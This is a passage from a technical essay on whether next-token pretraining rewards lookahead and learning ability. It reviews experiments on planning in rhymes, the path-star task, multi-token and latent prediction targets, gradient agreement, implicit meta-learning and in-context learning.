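Oesterheld's toy model has three parts. The first, $f$, reads an input and produces an internal summary. The second, $g_1$, predicts the first token from the summary. The third, $g_2$, predicts the second token from the summary and the true first token. Both losses train $f$, so its summary has to be useful for both predictions.

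Suppose the first token depends on a coin flip and the second on which of eight cities the input mentions, and $f$ has room to pass on only one of these facts. If both losses train $f$, it will pass on the city. The total loss is then $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, all of it on the first token. If only the first loss trains $f$, it will pass on the coin flip, and the total loss is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. If $f$ has room for both facts, it can pass on both, and both losses can be zero.

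With spare room, $f$ can help later predictions without sacrificing the current one, but off-diagonal credit may still be useful. A myopic $f$ with room for both facts would lose nothing by including the city, but its training doesn't reward this. The formal myopia gap is zero in this case because it compares the best myopic model with the best model overall, though the gap in an actual training run could still be large. In a transformer with enough capacity, later positions could also attend to the original tokens and compute the missing information themselves.

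Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested how much the two jobs compete in real networks by giving each its own state. They inserted a marker after every token. The model stores information for later use in the state at the token itself and predicts from the state at the marker, which tokens more than 64 places later cannot access. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens. Separation lowered the loss at every size, by 0.042 nats at 53 million weights and 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

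The markers also increase the computation per token, by up to a factor of two, so Monea and colleagues trained a control with the same extra computation but no separation. At the largest size, the ordinary model had a loss of 2.458, the control 2.410 and the separated model 2.390. Extra computation accounts for 0.048 nats of the improvement and separation for 0.020. At the smallest size, each accounts for 0.021 nats. As models grew, the benefit of separation stayed about the same, and the total advantage widened because the extra computation helped more.

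Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, went further and gave storing and predicting separate weights, without increasing the total computation. The storing part kept a record of the preceding token through its last layer but never became good at predicting the next one. Kim's best design beat an ordinary transformer at all four sizes tested, by 0.042 to 0.079 nats, with the smallest margin at the largest size, 327 million weights. At 92 million weights, separate weights alone accounted for 0.027 of the 0.064-nat margin. The rest came from letting every predicting layer read the storing part's final output.

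These figures are close to the 0.02 nats that Wu and colleagues found with their locally myopic GPT-2. The three experiments used different designs and texts, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, all of them suggest that competition between present and future predictions raises the loss by a small but real amount in models of this size. None of them measures how much a network pre-caches, since a network with spare capacity could prepare extensively while barely raising the loss.

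### Help for later predictions, without steering

Off-diagonal credit rewards a computation for making later tokens of the same text easier to predict from the network's internal states, but it doesn't reward a prediction for making the text itself easier to predict. Oesterheld illustrates the difference with Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Given the input 10, the first token should be the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second the eleventh, 89. Suppose $g_2$ is too small to work out 89 from scratch but can add 55 and 34.

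$f$ can put 34 into the internal summary, where $g_2$ can use it, and the loss on the second token trains $f$ to do this. $g_1$ can't pass 34 to $g_2$ through its prediction, for example by predicting 55.0000000000034, because teacher forcing gives $g_2$ the true 55 whatever $g_1$ predicted. Training also penalises the extra digits, since they make the first prediction wrong.

Pretraining shapes the computation at each token to help predict later tokens as well as the next one, so one common description of pretraining, that each computation serves the next token alone, is wrong. A defender of the narrow view can accept this without conceding much, because the off-diagonal terms are part of the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss, and a programmer has to intervene to remove them. People who believe in longer loops can fairly claim this as one, but it extends only across the text the network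 processes at once, because no gradient runs from one training text back into the computation on another.

The limit on steering also depends on where the text comes from. Oesterheld points out that if $g_2$ received the model's own first answer during training, and gradients from its loss could flow back through that answer, training would push $f$ to influence what $g_1$ wrote.

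## How far ahead trained models look, and where they fail to

Pretraining can reward a computation at one token for helping to predict later ones, but we can't infer from this how far ahead trained models prepare. Some researchers have looked for such preparation inside these models, while others have built tasks that next-token training fails to teach.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a model looks ahead, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's features are patterns of internal activity that each stand for one concept, and those for candidate rhyme words became active at the line break, before it had written any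 of the second line. The researchers then suppressed the features for the planned word and activated those for a different one. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but only if they intervened at the line break.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds a definition of planning on this experiment. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's internal state isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always wrote "0, 2, 4, 6" would have easily predictable future tokens without needing to plan.

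Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a", and only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. When they switched off the features for the planned word, the models produced "an" less reliably. When they multiplied those features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, the model did much better. This worked even at 4 and 8 billion weights, so the medium-sized models seem to have the mechanism without using it reliably.

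The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest found a rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound only near the end. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet, and the two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they took lines written with and without this change, removed the last word and had the model finish them while steering it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the change had not made the earlier words in the line lead to the new rhyme any better.

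This makes some of the evidence from other models harder to interpret. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that altering the internal state at the last word of the first line could change the rhyme in all 23 models tested. A model that looks up the rhyme sound only at the last moment would respond the same way. Altering the state at the line break, as in the Anthropic experiment, worked in only some of the models. In *Where's the Plan?*, a 2026 study of three model families, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced that state with one from another text, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

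There is better evidence for planning over a word or two. *What's the plan?* also reports that steering a model towards a particular answer to a question changed the article ("a" or "an") it wrote before the answer, in all 23 models. The effect was stronger in instruction-tuned models, so post-training may account for some of the planning.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. They add that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even if the model wrongly predicted "a". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake.

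### The next eight tokens

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured how much a model's internal state reveals about upcoming text while the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained by reinforcement learning on the study's twelve tasks. For each token of the reasoning, they fed the internal state into a probe, a small network trained to predict each of the next eight tokens. A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the probe's five best guesses.

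In the smaller model, the probe was right more than half the time for the next two tokens, and its accuracy generally fell from there to the eighth. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell similarly but was lower throughout. The exceptions were tasks with a regular structure, such as Parity, where the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The reasoning on such tasks repeats a fixed pattern, so the probe could predict distant tokens much as it could in "0, 2, 4, 6".

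A low score doesn't rule out a plan, because a model could have settled on its next step but not the wording. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by also training probes to predict the final answer, which had only a few possible values. On Parity, they checked the smaller model's state each time it finished counting one of the last four digits. The probe gave the right answer probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.97, where guessing would give 0.50. Although all the digits were in the question, the probe couldn't reliably predict the answer from the model's state until the model had counted the last digit.

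On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning, but its predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it.

These models had all been through reinforcement learning or other post-training, so pretraining alone can't explain the short horizon. A model that reasons in writing can also use its earlier text as a record of its plan, which reduces the need to hold a long plan in its internal state.

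### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that is easy to solve by looking ahead but that next-token training fails to teach. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, followed by the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. It then has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Here is a small example with three arms:

- 7 → 3 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 2 → 6 → 0

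The model sees the nine connections in random order, and the numbers change from graph to graph. If the centre is 7 and the goal is 8, the right answer is "7 5 1 8". The simplest method is to work backwards. Only 1 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 1, so the first step from 7 must be to 5.

Under teacher forcing, the model makes these predictions after the centre:

| Answer so far | Next token | What the model needs to do |
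|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the arm back from the goal |
| 7 5 | 1 | Find the connection that starts at 5 |
| 7 5 1 | 8 | Find the connection that starts at 1 |

Only the first prediction requires looking ahead. For the later ones, the training text already includes the start of the right arm, so the model can look up one connection at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

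A model that has learned only to look up connections has to guess the first step. It gives each of the three arms a probability of one third, so its loss is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, on that token and zero on the other two tokens. If each arm had ten nodes, its average loss would be only 0.11 nats per token, though it would still choose the wrong arm two times in three.

Training doesn't eventually teach the model to trace the arm, even though the loss on the first token still penalises the guess. Once the model has learned the lookup, the later tokens no longer provide a useful signal. A partly correct method doesn't reduce the loss on the first token, because one wrong step leads to an arbitrary point in the graph. Suppose the method has three steps and the network could use any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 1,000 combinations works, and getting two steps right is no better than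 getting none right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to find the method grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, on 200,000 graphs. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking an arm at random. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first step, and the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal.

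When the researchers reversed the answers, so that a model had to write "8 1 5 7", even models trained from scratch could learn the task, because each step was now a simple lookup that required no looking ahead. In another experiment, they replaced the answer tokens in the input with uninformative markers, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard to learn, but models succeeded on some of the easier graphs, learning the tokens nearest the goal first.

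The equivalence between next-token predictors and models that score whole texts implies that a perfect next-token predictor would choose the right arm. The models therefore failed because training didn't find such a predictor. This counts against the claim that training favours general patterns over narrow ones with the same loss. Tracing the arm would also have given perfect accuracy on the training graphs, but the models fitted those graphs in a way that didn't carry over to new ones.

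### Too much help

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the task's difficulty comes from how it presents the problem, and that the result is weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training so that small transformers couldn't memorise them. The models still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. But several minor changes made the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing.

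One change was to let the goal be any node on the arm. In the example above, if the goal is 5, the model only has to notice that 5 is next to the centre. If the goal is 1, it has to trace one connection back, and if the goal is 8, it has to trace two. The easy cases teach the model a step that it can reuse in the harder ones. Mixing graphs of different sizes also worked, as did hiding some of the answer tokens during training. Frydenlund attributes these successes to breaking the task into smaller ones that the model can learn separately. The lookup was still available in some of the successful versions, so removing it isn't essential.

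Another experiment suggests that the difficulty may lie in following an arm rather than choosing one. Before answering, models had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs. They learned to identify these nodes but usually couldn't match them, although matching them only requires following one arm from a given point. Frydenlund concludes that the models struggle to reconstruct an arm, whether or not they have to plan.

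This refutes the broad claim that next-token training can't teach the task. But every method became less reliable as the graphs grew, so the result doesn't show that such training teaches search well. The successful changes also depended on someone knowing which easier problems to include. Ordinary text probably contains many easier versions of its own problems, such as short proofs alongside long ones, but nobody arranged them to teach a particular skill.

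### Adding targets further ahead

Another response is to change the loss. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same internal state. With $K$ outputs, the loss for a text is

$$-\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta^{(k)}(w_{t+k}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t).$$

With $K=1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss. A larger $K$ makes the lookup less useful on the path-star task, because the model has to predict the second step before it sees the first. Developers have used multi-token prediction in large models, including DeepSeek-V3. But Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that even with four extra outputs, a model couldn't solve a two-arm graph with paths of length eight.

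Mahajan and colleagues instead had the model predict a summary of the later text. In the simplest version, the model predicts which tokens will appear, regardless of their order. This version solved the path-star task perfectly. For ordinary text, where much of what comes later is unpredictable, they trained a second model to read from right to left. The main model then learned to predict the second model's internal state, which emphasises the parts of the later text that help predict the next token. This method roughly doubles the training computation.

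Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used the model's own internal states as targets. A small extra network, $g$, receives the state $h_t$ and the next token, and has to predict the next state:

$$\hat h_{t+1}=g(h_t,w_{t+1}).$$

Unlike the transformer, $g$ can't look back at earlier tokens, so if it predicts every state correctly, $h_t$ must already contain everything from the earlier text that helps predict the rest. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens. On the path-star task, the method reached nearly 100% accuracy on all three types of graph tested, with the original limit of 200,000 training examples.

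Later work varies the idea. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict its own states several tokens ahead without seeing the tokens in between. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, coarser prediction that covers several tokens at once. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) lets the model run its internal state several steps forward before writing a token, and trains those steps to match the true text.

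| Method | Test | Next-token training | With added target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | Countdown | 46.4% | 56.7% |
| Noci and colleagues | 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Mahajan and colleagues | ARC-Easy (general reasoning) | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Mahajan and colleagues | GSM8K (mathematics, 16 attempts) | 71.6% | 70.5% |
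| Shi and colleagues | HumanEval (programming) | 8.8% | 11.3% |

The Sudoku model also does more computation for each answer. A control with extra tokens but no lookahead target stayed at 12.5%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same training text but not the same computation, so the cause of their improvement is less clear.

The added targets often make the model slightly worse at predicting the next token. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity was 10.52 with next-token training alone, 10.83 to 10.88 with their method and 10.90 to 11.00 with multi-token prediction. Their method raised the loss by about 0.03 nats per token. Czinczoll and colleagues nearly avoided such an increase. Perplexity per byte was 1.683 with next-token training, at most 1.685 with the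 basic versions of their method and 1.698 to 1.762 with three kinds of multi-token prediction.

### What the gains mean for the dispute

Adding explicit long-range targets makes a large difference on Countdown and Sudoku, which we wouldn't expect if next-token training already optimised long-range structure in practice. The narrow view can easily explain this result. On this view, training didn't produce lookahead because no part of the loss directly rewarded it, and lookahead improved when researchers added a part that did.

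The gains on ordinary language tests are much smaller. In the experiment by Teoh and colleagues, average accuracy on eight tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Either next-token training already captures most of the long-range structure these tests require, or the tests require little of it. The small myopia gap on web text fits either explanation.

Defenders of a higher-order objective can also reply that the path-star task removes the signal that would normally teach lookahead. Its numbers have no meaning, its graphs all have the same shape, and its answers don't show how the path was found. If the training text included the path from the goal back to the centre before the answer, every token would require only a lookup, and Frydenlund found that models learn this version easily. Much human writing includes the reasoning behind its conclusions, and reasoning models write out their reasoning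 before they answer.

This reply is less convincing for Countdown, a number puzzle that nobody designed to defeat next-token training. But even there, the training examples show only the finished solution, not the failed attempts a person might make first.

A test on routes through Manhattan is harder to dismiss, because the streets have a real, fixed layout that every route reflects. Teoh and colleagues trained models on 91 million random routes, written as turn-by-turn directions. On routes like those in training, every model's top prediction was always a legal turn. The researchers then gave the models new pairs of starting points and destinations, and replaced the models' chosen turn with a random legal one 75% of the time. The model trained only to predict the next token still produced a valid route in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the models also trained to predict multiple tokens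 or future internal states. Next-token training had therefore taught the model much of the map, but the added targets taught a version that was more reliable when the route changed.

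## Which updates last over a training run

Each token-level update changes weights that later updates change again. Over a long run, some changes build up and others disappear, even if nobody adjusts the data during the run or compares rival models. People disagree about whether this process favours a general ability to learn, which would be a higher-order objective, or whether the outcome is an ordinary effect of the optimiser and the training text.

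### What examples share

Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of the loss is (1, 1) on one example and (1, −1) on another. The gradients sum to (2, 0), so together the examples change the first weight twice as much as either would alone and leave the second weight unchanged.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that adding gradients across examples explains why networks find general patterns even when they are large enough to memorise every example. A small step reduces the loss in proportion to the squared length of the summed gradient. If $m$ examples have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the squared length is $m$ times that of a single gradient. If the gradients are all the same, it is $m^2$ times, so the loss falls $m$ times faster.

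To test the idea, Chatterjee trained a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits after shuffling the labels on some of them. Images with wrong labels have less in common, so their gradients should reinforce one another less. The network eventually fitted every label, but it learned the correct ones faster, and learning slowed as the share of shuffled labels grew. In later experiments, Chatterjee and Zielinski found support for a link between agreement among gradients and performance on new examples, but also found that "this connection is complicated" (quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, 2022).

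Addition can also determine which of several solutions with equal loss training reaches. Suppose the score for the right answer on each of 99 examples is the sum of one weight that all the examples share and one private weight that affects only that example. Any split of the same total between the two gives the same loss. But if all the weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes the shared weight 99 times as much as any private one. The shared weight ends up providing 99% of the score, and it also helps on an unseen hundredth example.

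This is a small example of a known bias. When many settings of a linear model fit the data, gradient descent tends towards the "max-margin" solution, which leaves the widest gap between right and wrong answers for weights of a given size. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) applies this result to a simplified transformer and analyses how well the resulting model learns from examples in its input. In text, only a few tokens ever follow a given context, and many settings of the weights can approach the lowest possible next-token loss. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* extends the theory to this loss and works out which settings gradient descent selects in linear models.

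The update rule causes such cases, although a defender of a higher-order objective can point to them. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately. If it processed all 99 examples together, the shared and private weights would grow at about the same rate, and the shared weight would provide only half the score. The bias also doesn't favour every general method. On the path-star task, a partly correct method got no reinforcement, and the models failed on new graphs.

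In language models, cancellation becomes more important as training goes on. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights and tracked how the loss on each token changed. The overall improvement is

$$|\Delta L| = M(1-D),$$

where $M$ is the average size of the change per token, in either direction, and $D$ is the share that cancels out. Early in training, the improvement slowed abruptly. During this slowdown $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, while $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The rise in $D$ alone cut progress tenfold, because by then almost every improvement on some tokens came at the expense of others. In larger models the slowdown came at a lower loss, and the loss fell faster afterwards.

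### What two successive steps add

Adding two gradients assumes that both are computed at the same weights. In training, the first step moves the weights before the program computes the second gradient. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) calculated the effect of this change in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Meta-learning means training a network to learn new tasks quickly.

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights and $\alpha$ the step size. The first step moves the weights by $-\alpha g_1$. A matrix $H_2$, the Hessian, describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights change, so at the new weights that gradient is about $g_2-\alpha H_2g_1$. Together, the two steps move the weights by

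$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\alpha^2H_2g_1.$$

If the batches came in the opposite order, the last term would be $\alpha^2H_1g_2$. By the product rule, $H_2g_1+H_1g_2$ is the gradient of the dot product $g_1\cdot g_2$. The average over both orders is therefore

$$-\alpha(g_1+g_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The dot product of the two batches' gradients is positive when a small step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other. The two steps lower both losses and also push the weights towards places where the gradients are more closely aligned.

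The push toward agreement is weak. In Nichol and colleagues' analysis, the coefficient of the average $H_2g_1$ is $(k-1)\alpha/2$ times that of the average gradient over $k$ steps. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.001, this ratio is 0.0005 for two steps and about 0.05 for a hundred. The actual effect also depends on how sharply the gradients change as the parameters change. The approximation holds only while $\alpha k$ is small, so we can't use the formula to conclude that agreement comes to dominate a long run.

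The word "agreement" is also easy to overinterpret. Take a single weight $x$ with a value of 1, a step size of 0.1, and two losses, $\tfrac12x^2$ and $\tfrac32x^2$. The gradients at the start are 1 and 3, so adding them would move $x$ by 0.4, to 0.6. Two successive steps move it by only 0.37, in either order. The formula gives the same correction of 0.03, since the product of the gradients is $3x^2$, its slope at the start is 6, and $0.005\times6=0.03$. The correction does leave the product of the gradients larger than a single combined step would, but only because the first step brought $x$ closer to the minimum, where the slope is gentler, and so made the second step shorter.

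Much the same applies to ordinary pretraining, where developers shuffle the texts. Two successive batches are then random draws from one pool, and the average of $H_2g_1$ over many draws equals the term that two steps on the whole pool would produce. On average, the term therefore does not specially favor learning from one text in a way that helps with another.

The effect becomes useful when the batches come in blocks. Nichol and colleagues' Reptile algorithm takes several training steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and then goes on to another task. They tried it on sine waves with random heights and starting points. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them at once can do no better than output zero. The network trained with Reptile also output roughly zero at first, but after 32 steps on ten points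 from a new wave, it closely matched the whole curve. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions but differ greatly in how fast they learn. But with only one step per task, Reptile is the same as ordinary training.

Researchers who want this effect in language models add it deliberately. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) continued pretraining on new text. Every few batches, it moved the weights part of the way back to earlier values, as Reptile does, to reduce interference between updates.

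### Learning which sources to trust

There is some evidence that ordinary training can teach a model how much to learn from a text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Some training texts were questions and answers about these people, such as when xyz was born. Others were definitions linking a string to a person, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags.

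In the first stage of training, definitions with tag A named the right person and definitions with tag B named the wrong one. In the second stage, the model saw only correct definitions of new strings, half with each tag, and no questions about them. After this training, the model answered questions about the new strings.

The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, answered more questions correctly when the definition had tag A. Over 20 runs, the gap was small for ordinary questions about the person and considerably larger when the researchers asked directly for the name. The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so the model relied more on definitions with tag A when answering questions even though it had learned to predict both kinds about equally well.

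When tag A was no more reliable than tag B in the first stage, the tags made no difference. When they were 95% reliable, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the questions. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and in an image classifier. It was weak but statistically clear in a small network trained from scratch, so it doesn't depend on what a model learned about trustworthy sources in pretraining.

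Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that gradient agreement is part of the cause. After the first stage, before the model had seen the new definitions, the gradients of those with tag A were closer in direction to the gradients of the matching questions. Smith and colleagues had earlier found that training on small batches favours weights where gradients vary little between batches, and that this bias weakens as batches grow. The effect of the tags also weakened with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset. However, large batches lowered accuracy on every kind of question, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

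The model might also store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only those with tag A. The simplest version of this idea looks doubtful, because a linear probe on the model's internal state during a question couldn't detect which tag the definition had carried. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead suggests that the model infers how reliable a source is from facts it learned earlier in training. Similarly, the model might have learned that tag A means "is" and tag B means "is not". In a later summary of the work, Krasheninnikov (2024) objects that this doesn't explain why the model would change how it updates, and lists distinguishing the effect from more "mundane" generalisation as an open question.

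The result may have a mundane explanation. In the first stage, a model that used definitions with tag B would get the answers wrong, and the next-token loss would penalise it. Training would strengthen connections that let text with tag A influence later answers and weaken those that let text with tag B do so. New definitions would then pass through the same connections. Even so, what the model learned from earlier texts changed how much it learned from later ones, although no gradient runs from one training text to another.

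Nobody has yet shown the same effect on the data that developers use for real pretraining, though models do use source labels there. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a speedup of up to 33% from putting each document's web address before its text. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels, and detailed quality scores worked about as well as addresses. But an address also indicates a document's topic and style, which makes the text easier to predict whether or not the model treats the source as reliable. In experiments with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short passage.

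### Learning from examples in the prompt

The best-known candidate for a general learning ability is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel says in-context learning "emerged spontaneously from the training incentive to process long sequences".

The next-token loss rewards a model for using earlier tokens to predict later ones. Suppose each training text records ten flips of a trick coin, and the flips are all heads in half the texts and all tails in the rest. A model that ignores earlier flips can at best give each outcome a probability of 50%, for a total loss of 6.93 nats per text. A model that uses the first flip to predict the rest has a total loss of 0.69 nats, all from the first flip.

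Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues generalise this argument in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2024). They treat the context as a small dataset and the network as a learner that fits a new predictor to it before each token. The summed loss then equals the "prequential code length", the number of bits needed to transmit the dataset if sender and receiver both refit the predictor after every item. A learner that finds the pattern sooner needs fewer bits, and simple patterns take fewer examples to find. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training explicitly optimises a meta-learning objective.

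This is the strongest argument that training favours learning itself, and all of it is consistent with the narrow view. The code length is the next-token loss under another name, so an account based on either gives the same predictions. Their equivalence also doesn't establish how well training succeeds. In experiments on artificial tasks, Elmoznino and colleagues found that current methods can produce learners that fit the context too loosely and fail on new kinds of task.

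Whether in-context learning appears depends heavily on the data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could also copy its label from earlier in the sequence. They tested in-context learning on characters the model had never seen, with newly assigned labels.

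In-context learning grew stronger when more of the sequences were bursty and when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600. It grew stronger still when a character could have several labels or when its drawings varied more. All of these changes make memorising less useful or copying more useful. In most of the experiments, models that were good at in-context learning were bad at memorising, and vice versa. Models did well at both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly like those of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, didn't learn to use the context even with the same data and number of weights as the transformers.

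Work on induction heads supports the same explanation. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns: if "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, it makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that these heads appear after about

$$N = 574{,}000\times B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$$

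training tokens, where $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in each. For texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens with 16 texts per batch and 407 million with 512. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. Size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

Whether induction heads form depends on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably the first token predicts the second. They never formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer. For a simplified transformer and a minimal task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. They also found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. Ordinary gradient descent on text with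 repeated patterns is therefore enough to produce one.

### Does training favour the better learner?

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that small transformers can acquire in-context learning and then lose it. This suggests that a long run does not favour learning ability for its own sake. Their task was like that of Chan and colleagues, but with only two labelled characters before the one the model had to label. They swapped the two labels to find out which method a model was using. Early in training, the model followed the labels in front of it. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it shifted to the labels it had memorised, using the context only to narrow the choice to two.

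The two methods use many of the same components in the network's second layer. As the memorising method slowly developed, it helped in-context learning to appear, and then displaced it. In the original task, the final character and its match in the context were different drawings. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, in-context learning lasted.

An explanation based on the optimiser and the data predicts this pattern better than a general preference for learning does. It also predicts that correct labels are easier to learn than shuffled ones, that bursty data promote in-context learning, and that induction heads depend on repeated pairs. It fits implicit meta-learning less well. It can explain that result in hindsight, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone could have predicted it from knowing what the tags meant. A defender of a higher-order objective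 can also point out that Singh and colleagues used a two-layer network and a fixed set of labels, whereas web text keeps introducing new names and tasks that no model could have memorised.

A more direct test is whether pretraining leaves weights that learn well from further updates. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared pretrained language models with randomly initialised ones as both learned to forecast time series. In the pretrained models, gradients from different examples were aligned from the first step, and the loss fell at once. In the random ones, alignment stayed near zero until some point between steps 64 and 256, and the loss began to fall only after that. Pretraining made learning faster, but a random network has no useful features, so features that happen to be reusable could explain the whole difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show that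 training also selected for learning ability.

*Retrievable Gradients* (2026) found that pretrained models can learn badly from single updates. Its method stores gradients computed from documents and applies the relevant ones to the model's weights before the model answers a question. With ordinary next-token gradients, every model tested did worse on every benchmark than it did with no update. The gradients helped only after extra training that directly rewarded the model for learning useful things from them.

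## Choosing which tokens count: data filters, learned weights and reinforcement learning

Before a training program adds up the gradients from all the tokens in a batch, it can multiply each one by a number that determines how much that token counts. Filtering, data weighting and reinforcement learning all fit this description. They differ in how they set the number and in who wrote the text. If $c_t$ is the number for token $w_t$ and $\alpha$ is the step size, the change to the network's weights is

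$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\sum_t c_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where the sum runs over every token in the batch. Each gradient points in the direction that makes its token more probable. Researchers usually call $c_t$ a weight, but "multiplier" avoids confusion with the network's own weights.

| Method | Who wrote the text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining | Mostly people | 1 for every token |
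| Filtering | Mostly people | 1 for tokens to keep, 0 for the rest |
| Learned data weighting | Mostly people | A number chosen by a second model |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | How much better the whole answer did than expected |

The program computes the token gradients the same way in every row, so a longer loop can affect training by changing the multipliers. This makes the loop view precise enough to check.

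Multipliers change what the model learns to predict. Suppose that in some context token $v$ comes next with frequency $r_v$ and has the multiplier $c_v$. The average loss is then $-\sum_v r_v c_v\ln p_v$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary next-token loss on a text in which token $v$ comes next with frequency

$$\frac{r_v c_v}{\sum_u r_u c_u},$$

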